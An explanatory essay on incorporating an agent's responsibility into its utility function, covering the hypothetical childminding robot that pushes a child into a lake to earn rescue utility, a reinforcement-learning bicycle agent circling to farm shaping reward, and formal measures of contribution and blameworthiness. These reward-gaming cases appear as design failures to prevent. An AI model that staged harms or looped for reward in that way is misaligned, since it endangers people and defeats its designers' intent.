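# Building an agent's responsibility for outcomes into its utility function

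## Why an agent might cause a harm in order to repair it

A utility function assigns a number to each situation, and designers of robots and software agents use it to make a machine choose actions that lead to high numbers. This can go wrong when repairing a harm has high utility. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) gives the example of a childminding robot that gains a lot of utility by saving a child from drowning and loses a little when a child gets wet. If the robot is confident it can rescue the child, its best plan is to push a child into a lake and pull the child out. One remedy is to make the agent's utility depend on its own part in an outcome, so that rescuing a child it pushed scores lower than rescuing a child who slipped.

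The robot is imaginary, and Yun and colleagues describe their ideas as preliminary and ask others to look for similar cases. But the problem extends beyond lakes, because an agent has a reason to cause a harm whenever it would gain more utility from repairing the harm than it would lose by causing it.

### Utility, expected utility and histories

An agent often cannot be sure what its action will lead to, so it needs a way to score actions as well as situations. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker puts being dry but encumbered at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability given that act:

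EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would be better, with an expected utility of 4.4 rather than 4. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which choice is best.

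The robot acts repeatedly, so it also needs a map of which situations can follow which. Yun and colleagues describe a situation, which they call a "possible world", by the statements that are true in it, such as "the baby is in the water". An action has a prerequisite, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a consequence, which holds afterwards. Rescuing the baby requires that the baby is in the water, and afterwards the baby is rescued and out of the water. The whole map is called a transition system. It consists of the situations, the moves between them, the action that goes with each move, and the starting point. One action can lead to several situations. In another example, a boy does his homework and gets either a good grade or a bad one, and the map doesn't include probabilities for the two. Yun and colleagues leave that kind of uncertainty to future work.

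A history is a path through the map, made up of the situations an agent passes through and the actions and events that link them. Yun and colleagues record only the situations and infer the actions from the map, which has one action for each pair of situations. This is enough for their example, but it wouldn't be if children could also slip into the water, because the history would read "on the bank, then in the water" whether the robot pushed the child or stood ten metres away.

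### The lake example in numbers

Yun and colleagues' diagram of the lake example has four situations. The fifth, in which the child was never in the water, comes from their introduction, where they set the utility of not pushing at 0.

| Situation | Utility | How the robot gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Child rescued | 0.5 | Rescues the child from the water |
| Child in the water | −0.2 | Pushes the child |
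| Robot at home after a rescue | 0.5 | Goes home from the rescue |
| Robot at home, child still in the water | −0.3 | Goes home without a rescue |
| Child never in the water | 0 | Leaves the child alone |

The formal model lacks that fifth situation. It allows a push only after someone has rescued the baby, so the story must start with the baby in the lake or just out of it. Matching the model to the introduction requires one extra arrow, for a push from dry land, and the calculations below include that arrow.

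Suppose the robot adds up the utilities of the situations it passes through. Leaving the child alone gives a total of 0. One push and one rescue give −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so n rounds give 0.3n, and the robot's total grows the longer it continues. Going home is the final state in the diagram. A robot that goes home after its last rescue gets a further 0.5, while one that pushes the child and goes home without a rescue ends on −0.5. The robot therefore has good reason to rescue the child after each push, and it gains from pushing only because it does so. Yun and colleagues want a single rescue to score higher than a rescue followed by a push and a second rescue, but the plain sum gives 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

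Adding utilities over time also creates a problem that the umbrella example does not have. Subtracting 0.4 from all five utilities changes no single choice between situations, but it makes totals depend on how many situations a history contains. A push and a rescue then total −0.5, which is worse than leaving the child alone for one moment (−0.4) but better than doing so for two (−0.8). A fair comparison therefore needs histories of equal length, and over equal lengths the push and rescue total 0.3 more than leaving the child alone, wherever the zero point lies.

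How confident does the robot have to be? Yun and colleagues do not work this out, but their numbers allow it. Let p be the probability that a rescue succeeds, and suppose that after a failure the robot goes home with the child still in the water. The expected utility of a push is then

−0.2 + 0.5p − 0.3(1 − p)

and this is above 0 when p is greater than 0.625. An obvious response is to make the bad ending worse. The scale that Yun and colleagues use stops at −1, and putting −1 in place of −0.3 raises the threshold only to 0.8. On a scale without a floor the threshold creeps towards 1 and never gets there. A heavier penalty for drowning buys a robot that pushes children in only where it is very sure of getting them out.

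Cutting the reward works better. If a rescued child scored 0, the same as a dry one, then a push and a rescue would score −0.2 and the robot would leave children alone. It would still rescue a child who had fallen in, because going home instead would score −0.3. In an example this small, a designer can therefore remove the incentive without mentioning responsibility. But the robot would still treat a push and a fall as the same loss. If the numbers add across children, it would push one child in to stop two others from falling, because that would score −0.2 instead of −0.4. Whether that is a fault is a moral question, and people disagree about cases like it. A designer who thinks it is a fault needs a utility function that depends on who did what.

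### Causing a harm, being to blame for it, and having a duty to prevent it

Yun and colleagues suggest that people would avoid behaving like the robot because they recognise that others would blame them for the situation and would not reward them for the rescue. But "responsibility" can mean more than blame. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a philosophy blog, retells the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a reckless captain whose ship sank in a post on the philosopher Nicole Vincent. Hart uses the word to mean the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability. Vincent distinguishes six senses. For an agent choosing an action, the important distinction is between causing an outcome, being to blame for it, and having a duty to prevent it.

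Causing an outcome is the most minimal kind of responsibility. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a breakdown, but nobody blames the gasket. Blame also depends on what the agent believed before it acted. *Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates the difference with a marksman who may or may not have the live bullet. His degree of responsibility for the death is 1 if he has it and 0 if he doesn't. His degree of blame is the probability he assigned to having it. A marksman who wrongly rules it out therefore has responsibility 1 and blame 0, while one who is wrongly certain he has it has responsibility 0 and blame 1.

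Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also judge blame by the probabilities an agent holds beforehand, and they reduce it when the alternative would have required a sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, Bob carries little blame for Tom's death. They define intention separately, so that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action not affected that outcome. By that test the lake robot intends the child to be in the water, since otherwise it has nobody to rescue. An agent can use these judgements while choosing because they depend only on information available before it acts.

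A duty is a forward-looking responsibility. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) describe forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to bring something about or prevent it, and backward-looking responsibility as being accountable for something that has occurred. A robot that knowingly pushes a child into the water has caused the soaking and is to blame for it. If it backs into a child it had no means of detecting, it has caused the soaking but is not to blame. A robot that stands on the bank while a child who slipped in drowns has failed in a duty to rescue. Parker and colleagues also count it as causally responsible if it could have prevented the death, but they call this "passive" responsibility, for allowing an outcome, and distinguish it from "active" responsibility, for bringing one about. On Vincent's account, duties also matter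 to backward-looking responsibility, because most outcomes have many causes and a duty gives a reason to single out one agent among them.

The rest of the discussion is about how the agent itself uses causation and blame when it chooses. Duties get less attention, partly because someone else has to set them and partly because a duty to rescue would not stop the lake robot from pushing children in, since it rescues every child it pushes.

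Responsibility looks backward, so it is odd to use it to choose an action before anything has happened. Parker and colleagues deal with this through responsibility anticipation, in which the agent works out before acting whether a plan might leave it responsible for an outcome, given everything the other agents might do. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, likewise treat responsibility as a value that a system can use in its own decisions. An agent can do this without being a moral agent. Parker and colleagues choose not to formalise moral responsibility, which they think requires an agent to know that its actions could lead to the outcome, but also requires more than that knowledge.

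### Two kinds of aggregation

An aggregation function turns several numbers into one. The literature uses the term for two different purposes, and it is easy to apply a result about one to the other by mistake.

Yun and colleagues combine the utilities of the situations in a history into a sequence score, σ, between −1 and 1, where higher is better. Hiller and colleagues aggregate over decisions instead. They give each relevant decision a contribution, r, from 0 to 1, for how far it helped to bring about an undesirable outcome, and combine these into a responsibility score, R, where higher is worse. If a robot pushes a child into the water and then rescues the child, the sequence score combines −0.2 for the push and 0.5 for the rescue. The responsibility score for "the child has been in the water" combines 1 for the push, which made that outcome certain, and 0 for the rescue. The robot can't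 earn credit for the rescue in the responsibility score, because contributions are never negative.

The result in that example depends heavily on how the outcome is worded. Hiller and colleagues mark outcomes as undesirable at the ends of a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and chance event. If the designer marks only the endings in which the child is still in the water, and a rescue is certain to succeed, the push scores 0 on all three of their proposed contribution measures, since the robot can still choose the rescue afterwards. To close this loophole, the designer has to mark every ending in which the child was in the water at any point.

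In both settings, the plain sum can fall outside the allowed range. Four rounds of pushing and rescuing add up to 1.2, which is more than Yun and colleagues allow for a sequence score. Hiller and colleagues note that a sum of contributions can exceed 1 and so fails their definition of an aggregation function, but they still study it as the natural way to combine contributions.

To include responsibility in an agent's utility function, a designer first has to decide what to assign utility to, because a utility for each situation doesn't reflect how that situation came about. The designer then needs a measure of what each decision contributed, a rule for combining these measurements over time and across agents, and a weight for the total against the agent's other goals. The agent then has to plan using the resulting utility function, and the designer has to test whether a lower responsibility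 score goes with less harm.

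## Deciding whether utility attaches to states, changes or histories

A designer can attach utility to a state (a single situation), to a change from one state to the next, or to a whole history. So far, the lake robot's utilities have been attached to states, so a child in the water scores −0.2 however the child got there. Attaching utility to changes or histories lets the designer account for more of what happened, but also requires assigning more numbers. In the comparisons below, the robot starts on the bank with a dry child, and the score covers the next two moments so that the histories are equal in length.

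### Scoring states

Yun and colleagues attribute the lake problem to attaching utilities to single states, and conclude that the robot needs a score for sequences. Their numbers also have a simpler fault. They justify giving a rescued child 0.5 and a child in the water −0.2 by saying that the rescued child is better off, which is true but doesn't settle how a rescued child compares with one who was never in danger. With a child who was never in danger at 0, the robot prefers a rescued child by 0.5, a preference few parents would share.

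Cutting the value of a rescued child to 0 removes the incentive to push, but it also reduces the difference in utility between rescuing the child and going home without doing so from 0.8 to 0.3. Raising the value of a dry child to 0.5 instead keeps that difference at 0.8. It also removes the incentive to push, because two moments with a dry child then score 1, compared with 0.3 for a push followed by a rescue.

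The only safe setting is to value a rescued child no more than one who was never in danger. Even a small bonus for "rescued" can give the robot a reason to push a child into the water if it receives the bonus at every moment afterwards. Suppose a rescued child scores 0.51 and one who was never in danger scores 0.5. A push lowers the robot's utility by 0.7 for the moment the child spends in the water, then raises it by 0.01 in every later moment, so the total gain exceeds the loss from the 71st later moment on. Without discounting, any bonus eventually outweighs the loss from a push.

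Equal values still give a fall and a push the same score, which is 0.3 if there is a rescue. To separate them, the designer could write the cause into the state. Yun and colleagues already do something like this, because one of the three statements they use to describe a situation, "John rescued the baby", is about the past. Adding "John pushed the baby" would let a utility function on states treat the two cases differently. If the designer writes the whole past into the state, scoring states becomes the same as scoring histories, so the choice between them is partly about how much the robot has to remember.

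### Scoring changes

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, encountered a version of the lake problem in the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a short road on which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

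Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such guidance without creating a loop worth repeating. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks rewards the longer the agent waits for them. On Klassen's road the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, so a step back lowers it by 3. Going forward and back now gives a total reward of −2, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

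The reason is a telescoping sum, in which each term cancels part of the next. With no discounting (γ = 1), a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ collects

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, so a path that ends where it began (sₙ = s₀) has a total of 0, whatever states it passed through. With discounting, the total over n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so a single loop may total slightly more or less than 0. Over an endless future, if the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 and every path totals −Φ(s₀).

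Adding F therefore lowers the value of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), and leaves their order unchanged. If γ = 1, this also requires a potential of 0 at the final state. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an added reward not of this form can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve the best policies.

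This guarantee is unwelcome for the lake robot. If pushing children in is the best policy under its existing utility function, it remains the best policy after the designer adds any potential-based term. Shaping was built to help an agent find the policy that is already best under its reward, but the designer of the lake robot wants a different policy.

A designer might instead replace the old score with changes in utility, using the state utilities as potentials and letting the final one count. With the dry child at 0, the push scores −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 and the rescue scores 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7, for a total of 0.5. Pushing the rescued child back in scores −0.7, and a second rescue scores 0.7, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the cycle. But it still gains 0.5 from the first push and rescue, more than the 0.3 it got from adding up states, because that path starts with a dry child and ends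 with a rescued one. The utility of the child's moment in the water cancels out of the sum, and would do so even if it were −1.

Giving the dry child the same utility as the rescued one helps less here than it did for states. The push then scores −0.7 and the rescue 0.7, for a total of 0, the same as for leaving the child alone. The robot is therefore indifferent between pushing the child in before rescuing it and leaving it alone.

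A reward for a change can also depend on the action, rather than just on a difference in potential, so the designer can penalize pushing itself. If the robot adds up state utilities and subtracts 0.5 for each push, a push and a rescue together score −0.2, while a fall and a rescue still score 0.3. This works only if the robot records its actions as well as the situations.

### Scoring histories

The general reason for looking beyond the end result is that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing, as the economist Amartya Sen argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). Sen separates a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair but, left to choose,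 takes a less comfortable one. The guest seems inconsistent if only the seating is considered, but is choosing consistently among comprehensive outcomes.

For the robot, "the child is out of the water" is a culmination outcome, and "the robot pushed the child and then pulled the child out" is a comprehensive one. A utility function on histories can rank comprehensive outcomes however the designer likes. One simple version adds up the original state utilities but gives no credit for rescuing a child whom the robot pushed. A push followed by a rescue then scores −0.2 instead of 0.3. Leaving a dry child alone scores 0, so the robot does that. If it knocks a child in by mistake, it still rescues the child, because its total would be −0.5 if it went home instead.

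This robot has a different fault. It assigns a utility of 0.3 to an afternoon in which a child slips and it rescues them, and 0 to an uneventful afternoon. It will not push anyone, but it has no reason to fix a loose plank on the jetty and some reason to leave it loose. Scoring histories does not fix the mistake of valuing "rescued" above "never in danger", so the designer has to correct that separately.

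### Expressing duties as a ranking of outcomes

Philosophers have done something similar with moral duties. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. Duties such as "do not break promises" seem not to fit, because they forbid an act even when it leads to a better result. Consequentializing a theory of duties means ranking outcomes so that the same acts are right under act-consequentialism. *Consequentializing moral theories*, by Douglas Portmore, does this by taking whatever is relevant to an act's rightness in the original theory and making it relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead. An outcome here includes everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself.

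Counting the act as part of the outcome is not enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the case of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If every broken promise is equally bad, Abe should break his, because that results in one broken promise instead of two, but the common view is that he should not. Consequentializers usually respond by making the ranking relative to the agent, so that Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which the other two keep theirs.

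A robot's designer faces the same choice. If the utility function subtracts 1 for every push by anyone, the robot will push one child to stop two other robots from each pushing one. Subtracting only for the robot's own pushes prevents that, but the robot would still push once today if this were the only way to avoid pushing twice tomorrow. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may break a rule once to avoid breaking it more often later.

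*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes Jamie Dreier's claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. Campbell Brown disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a theory on which act A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A has no counterpart if the ranking of outcomes must be transitive. Some philosophers reply that a ranking may be circular, but a robot that compares numbers cannot use that reply, because "greater than" is transitive. An ordinary ranking also cannot capture a dilemma in which every available act is wrong. If every route across the jetty knocks some child into the water, a utility function will still rank the least bad route highest, and that route will count as the right one.

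Critics also complain that the ranking reverses the order of explanation. W. D. Ross thought we count broken promises as bad only because it is wrong to break them, so their badness cannot make it wrong. Portmore and others answer that an agent has a special responsibility for its own acts, which gives it an independent reason to prefer the outcomes in which it does no wrong. A designer need not settle this dispute. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory of duties only to apply decision theory to it when information is imperfect, and a robot that compares expected utilities needs its duties in numerical form for the same reason.

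### Why a free ranking explains nothing

If a utility function may rank histories in any order, it can fit any behaviour. As AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. For example, a robot that always pushes children in and walks away maximises a utility function that gives a history 1 for as long as the robot has kept to this habit and 0 from the first departure onwards. We therefore can't predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function over histories.

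In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, Paul Hurley raises a related objection to the philosophers' project. He argues that when they try to consequentialize Kantian ethics or Aristotelian virtue ethics, they either leave out something that matters to the original theory's verdicts or include it and no longer have a substantive form of consequentialism.

A free ranking of histories gives a designer no practical guidance. To rank the histories, the designer must already know which behaviour is wanted in each case, and there are far too many cases to go through. A robot with two options at each of 20 moments has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of choices, even if nothing else in the world varies.

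Formal properties solve this problem. They are conditions that a rule for scoring histories must meet whatever the particular utilities are, and each one excludes some rankings. Yun and colleagues propose nine. One of them, non-recovery, is that extending a history can never raise its score. The plain sum violates non-recovery because the rescue raises the lake robot's total from −0.2 to 0.3.

But non-recovery does not exclude the robot that pushes and walks away, because that robot's score starts at 1, can drop to 0, and never rises. Weak additivity, another of the nine properties, does exclude it. Under weak additivity, adding a situation with positive utility must not lower the score, and adding one with negative utility must not raise it. If the robot breaks its habit and rescues the child, it adds a situation with utility 0.5, but its score falls from 1 to 0. The plain sum satisfies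 weak additivity, except that it can go outside the allowed range, so neither property is enough on its own.

Weak additivity has this power because it ties the score of a history to utilities that the designer fixed beforehand, so an account of an agent's behaviour in these terms can be wrong. If a robot with those utilities can rescue a child without sacrificing anything and does not, no rule that satisfies weak additivity can explain a strict preference for walking away. The properties give a designer a small number of general commitments to argue about, instead of a million separate rankings. They do not settle which rule is right, and the designer still needs moral reasons for choosing those properties.

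### A child who fell and a child the robot pushed

The table compares how each option scores two cases, one in which the child fell in and one in which the robot pushed the child. The scores cover two moments, and the rescue succeeds in both cases. A dry child has a utility of 0 or 0.5, and all the other utilities are as Yun and colleagues set them. Only the history score gives no credit for rescuing a child the robot pushed.

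| Scoring rule | Child stays dry | Child falls, robot rescues | Robot pushes, then rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, dry child at 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| States, dry child at 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Changes in utility, dry child at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changes in utility, dry child at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History, dry child at 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| History, dry child at 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

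Only the last row ranks a dry child above an accident and an accident above a push. Scoring states needs the fewest numbers, and correcting the value of a dry child is enough if the only aim is to stop the robot from staging rescues. Scoring differences in utility does worse on this test than scoring states, though it removes the gain from cycling through the same states. Adding a penalty for the push itself to the corrected state utilities would give the same ranking as the last row without looking back over the history.

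So a push alone does not prove that the robot needs a utility function over histories, but a delayed harm makes a better case for one. Suppose the robot takes down a fence at noon to shorten its route, and at three o'clock a child wanders through the gap and falls in. The fall itself is the same change as any other fall. The designer could penalize the robot for taking down fences, but the penalty would be the same whether a child fell in or someone put the fence back at one o'clock. A score for the whole history can depend on both the fence's removal and the fall, though it requires extra memory. To set the penalty, the designer needs a measure of how much taking down the fence contributed to the fall.

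## Measuring how much a single decision contributed to an outcome

Suppose a robot took down a fence at noon and a child fell in at three. The robot contributed only indirectly, and how much depends on what else could have happened: whether anyone was likely to come by, whether the fence would have stopped them, and whether the robot could still have put it back. Researchers quantify the contribution using either a decision tree that assigns no probabilities to other people's choices or a causal model in which the agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure about.

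### The decision tree

Hiller and colleagues use decision trees in which the designer marks some endings as undesirable. The trees branch at three kinds of node. At a decision node, one agent chooses among its actions. At a chance node, each branch has a known probability. At an ambiguity node, the designer knows which branches are possible but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities.

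Heitzig and Hiller (2020) gave an earlier and fuller account of the same tree in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*. They use climate science to show why both kinds of uncertainty are needed. One official estimate gives a 66% probability of limiting warming to 1.5 °C if no more than a further 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide are emitted. This probability belongs at a chance node. When several climate models give different results and nobody can say how likely each is to be right, that uncertainty belongs at an ambiguity node.

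An agent may also be unsure where in the tree it is. In one of Heitzig and Hiller's examples, an agent can shoot at a prisoner but doesn't know whether the gun is loaded. The tree has one decision node for the loaded gun and one for the empty gun. These two nodes form an information set, a group of nodes that the agent can't tell apart, so its plan must choose the same action at both.

A strategy, s, is a plan for all of the agent's remaining decisions. A scenario, z, specifies everything outside the agent's control except the results of chance events with known probabilities: how each ambiguity turns out, what the other agents do, and which node of its information set the agent is actually at. Once s and z are fixed, only those chance events remain uncertain, so the tree determines the likelihood ℓ(v, s, z) of reaching an undesirable outcome from node v.

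Other agents' choices never get probabilities, even when the agent has a fair idea of what the others will do. Hiller and colleagues exclude such probabilities because they are extremely hard to assess objectively and would let an agent excuse itself by pointing to what others were expected to do. Heitzig and Hiller add that other people have free will, so a belief about how they will behave cannot justify an action.

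### Three measures of contribution

All three measures start from the best the agent can still do. Let

g(v, z) = the minimum of ℓ(v, s, z) over all strategies s

This is the lowest the agent can still make the likelihood of the undesirable outcome in scenario z. Let v[a] be the point the agent reaches by taking action a at v.

The increase in guaranteed likelihood compares the most favourable case before the action with the most favourable case after it. With g(v) as the minimum of g(v, z) over all scenarios,

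r_like(a) = g(v[a]) − g(v)

Risk taking compares the action with the best available one inside each scenario, and takes the scenario in which the action falls furthest short:

r_risk(a) = the maximum over z of [g(v[a], z) − g(v, z)]

Negligence subtracts the risk that the agent could not have avoided taking:

r_negl(a) = r_risk(a) − the minimum of r_risk(b) over all available actions b

An agent that picks the action with the lowest risk-taking score follows the rule decision theorists call minimax regret. An action's negligence score is its risk-taking score minus a number that is the same for every action at that node, so both measures rank the actions within a single decision in the same order. An agent that did the best it could can still have a risk-taking score above 0, but its negligence score is 0.

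If the only uncertainty is a known chance, the three measures agree. An agent that picks a 0.3 chance of the bad outcome over a 0.1 chance scores 0.2 on each.

Hiller and colleagues' formulas apply to the fence, though they do not discuss it. Suppose a child can fall in only if the fence is down, and the robot will have no later chance to put it back. Whether a child walks through the gap is someone else's choice, so it is part of the scenario. The child might stay away, so taking down the fence scores 0 on guaranteed likelihood. In the scenario where the child walks through, taking down the fence raises the likelihood of a fall from 0 to 1, so it scores 1 on risk taking and on negligence. If the designer instead modeled the child's walk as having a known probability of 0.1, all three scores would be 0.1.

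If the robot can put the fence back up at one o'clock, before any child arrives, taking it down at noon scores 0 on every measure, because the robot can still prevent the fall. Leaving it down at one o'clock scores 1 on risk taking and negligence. The contribution is therefore assigned to the last decision that could have prevented the fall with certainty, which may not be the decision a person would blame.

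### The car and the deer

An autonomous car approaches a deer on the road. If the car swerves, it avoids a crash with probability 0.3. If it holds steady, it hits the deer unless the deer moves, and the designer has no probability for the deer moving.

| Action | Deer moves | Deer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Evade | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold steady | 0 | 1 |
| Best available | 0 | 0.7 |

Before the car acts, the lowest possible likelihood is 0, which occurs if the car holds steady and the deer moves. Evading raises this minimum to 0.7 and holding steady leaves it at 0, so their scores for guaranteed likelihood are 0.7 and 0. For risk taking, evading scores 0.7 because it is 0.7 worse than the best action if the deer moves and matches it if the deer stays. Holding steady scores 0.3 because it matches the best action if the deer moves and is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 worse if the deer stays. Subtracting the smallest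 available risk, 0.3, from each risk-taking score gives negligence scores of 0.4 for evading and 0 for holding steady.

| Measure | Evade | Hold steady |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in guaranteed likelihood | 0.7 | 0 |
| Risk taking | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Negligence | 0.4 | 0 |

A car that minimised any of the three would hold steady. Only risk taking leaves it with a positive score for doing so.

The measures rank the car's options differently when it is better at swerving. If swerving succeeds with probability p, evading scores 1 − p on risk taking and holding steady scores p, so a car that minimised risk taking or negligence would start to evade once p passed 0.5. On guaranteed likelihood, evading scores 1 − p, but holding steady always scores 0 because the deer might move. A car that minimised guaranteed likelihood would therefore drive straight at the deer even if swerving succeeded 99% of the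 time, which is a serious fault in a rule for choosing actions. The same fault appears in another of Hiller and colleagues' examples, where two parts of a system can each run a costly test for a failure, and the failure goes unnoticed if neither does. If the part that goes first skips the test, it scores 0 on guaranteed likelihood, since the other part might run it, and 1 on both other measures.

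The result also depends on drawing the deer's behaviour as an ambiguity. If records showed that deer move out of the way only one time in ten, holding steady would lead to a crash with probability 0.9, compared with 0.7 for evading. The designer could then use a chance node, and holding steady would score 0.2 on all three measures, while evading would score 0. With an ambiguity node instead, the car holds steady. The formulas don't specify how good the evidence must be to justify using a chance node.

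### Why no measure can satisfy three reasonable conditions

Hiller and colleagues judge the measures by axioms, conditions that a measure of contribution ought to meet. Three of them are important for a single decision:

- Knowledge symmetry: an action makes the same contribution at every node of an information set.
- Avoidance: if an action certainly leads to a desirable outcome from the agent's actual node, and every other action certainly leads to an undesirable one, that action contributes 0.
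- Full contribution: if an action certainly leads to an undesirable outcome from the agent's actual node, and there are other actions, all of which certainly lead to a desirable one, that action contributes 1.

Each seems reasonable, but no measure satisfies all three. The proof uses two self-driving cars that approach each other on a two-lane street. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they crash. One car moves slightly earlier, and the second car can't see which way it went.

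Suppose the first car went left. Left is then safe for the second car and right leads to a crash, so by avoidance, left contributes 0. Suppose instead that the first car went right. Left now leads to a crash and right is safe, so by full contribution, left contributes 1. But the second car cannot tell the two cases apart, so by knowledge symmetry, left must contribute the same amount in both. No number is both 0 and 1. (The printed proof calls the actions "cinema" and "theater", apparently left over from another version of the game, but the argument is the same.)

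Any two of the axioms are compatible, and each of the three measures fails a different one. The table gives the second car's scores.

| Measure | Swerves the same way as the first car | Swerves the other way | Axiom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 1 | Knowledge symmetry |
| Risk taking | 1 | 1 | Avoidance |
| Negligence | 0 | 0 | Full contribution |

Hiller and colleagues' table of examples lists a guaranteed likelihood of 0 for both cars. That value is right for the first car, but in their proof that the measure fails knowledge symmetry, the second car gets 0 or 1, as above.

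They argue that knowledge symmetry should be kept because responsibility should not depend on factors outside an agent's knowledge. There is also a more practical reason to keep it when an agent has to use the score while choosing. The second car cannot minimise guaranteed likelihood, because that score depends on what the car cannot see.

The solution is to weaken avoidance and full contribution so that they apply only when their conditions hold at every node of the information set. An action then has to contribute 0 only if it is the one safe choice at every node where the agent might be, and 1 only if it is the one harmful choice at all of them. All three measures satisfy both weakened axioms, and risk taking and negligence also satisfy knowledge symmetry. But neither weakened axiom applies to the two cars, because neither direction is safe at both nodes. The designer still has to decide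 whether a car that could not have known better scores 1 or 0. Total scores require the same decision, in the form of a conflict between unavoidable responsibility and responsibility voids.

A yes-or-no definition has the same problem. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some decision leading to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it. The strategy only has to work from the actual node, not from every node in the agent's information set. In the two-car example, the second car would be responsible for every crash, because the other direction would have been safe from its actual node.

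### Degree of blameworthiness

The other approach starts from a causal model, a list of variables with an equation for each one showing how it depends on the others. To see what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, the modeller sets the action variable to another value and solves the equations again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the agent's probabilities for which model is correct and what the background conditions are. Unlike the tree, this approach allows probabilities for what other people will do.

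They compare an action a with each alternative b by how much more likely a makes the outcome:

δ(a, b) = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b))

They then reduce this number if b would have cost the agent more than a. With c for the expected cost of an action,

B(a, b) = δ(a, b) × [N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))] / N

The degree of blameworthiness of a is the largest value of B(a, b) over all alternatives b. N is larger than any of the costs, and increasing it makes the costs matter less.

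In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent that does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, before accounting for cost, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. They set no costs here, but suppose that pulling the lever costs 5 and doing nothing costs 0. The blameworthiness for the sixth death then falls to 0.8 × 5/10 = 0.4 with N = 10, or to 0.8 × 95/100 = 0.76 with N = 100.

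Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of this reduction somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation. The reduction makes sense for judging a person, but it is less obviously right for an agent that is choosing what to do, because a designer who already subtracts the burden of acting elsewhere in the utility function would count it twice. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies the same kind of comparison to decisions that people and AI systems make together, but discounts blameworthiness by the improvement in efficiency instead.

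Blameworthiness equals all three tree measures when the only uncertainty is a known chance and acting otherwise is no more burdensome, but it differs from them once other agents are involved. Suppose the second car on the two-lane street assigns a probability of 0.99 to the first car keeping right, because the law requires it. Going left would cause a crash with probability 0.99 and going right with probability 0.01, so blameworthiness is 0.98 for going left and 0 for going right. The second car therefore keeps right, as any sensible driver would. The tree measures give it no reason to keep right because they leave out both the probability and the legal duty.

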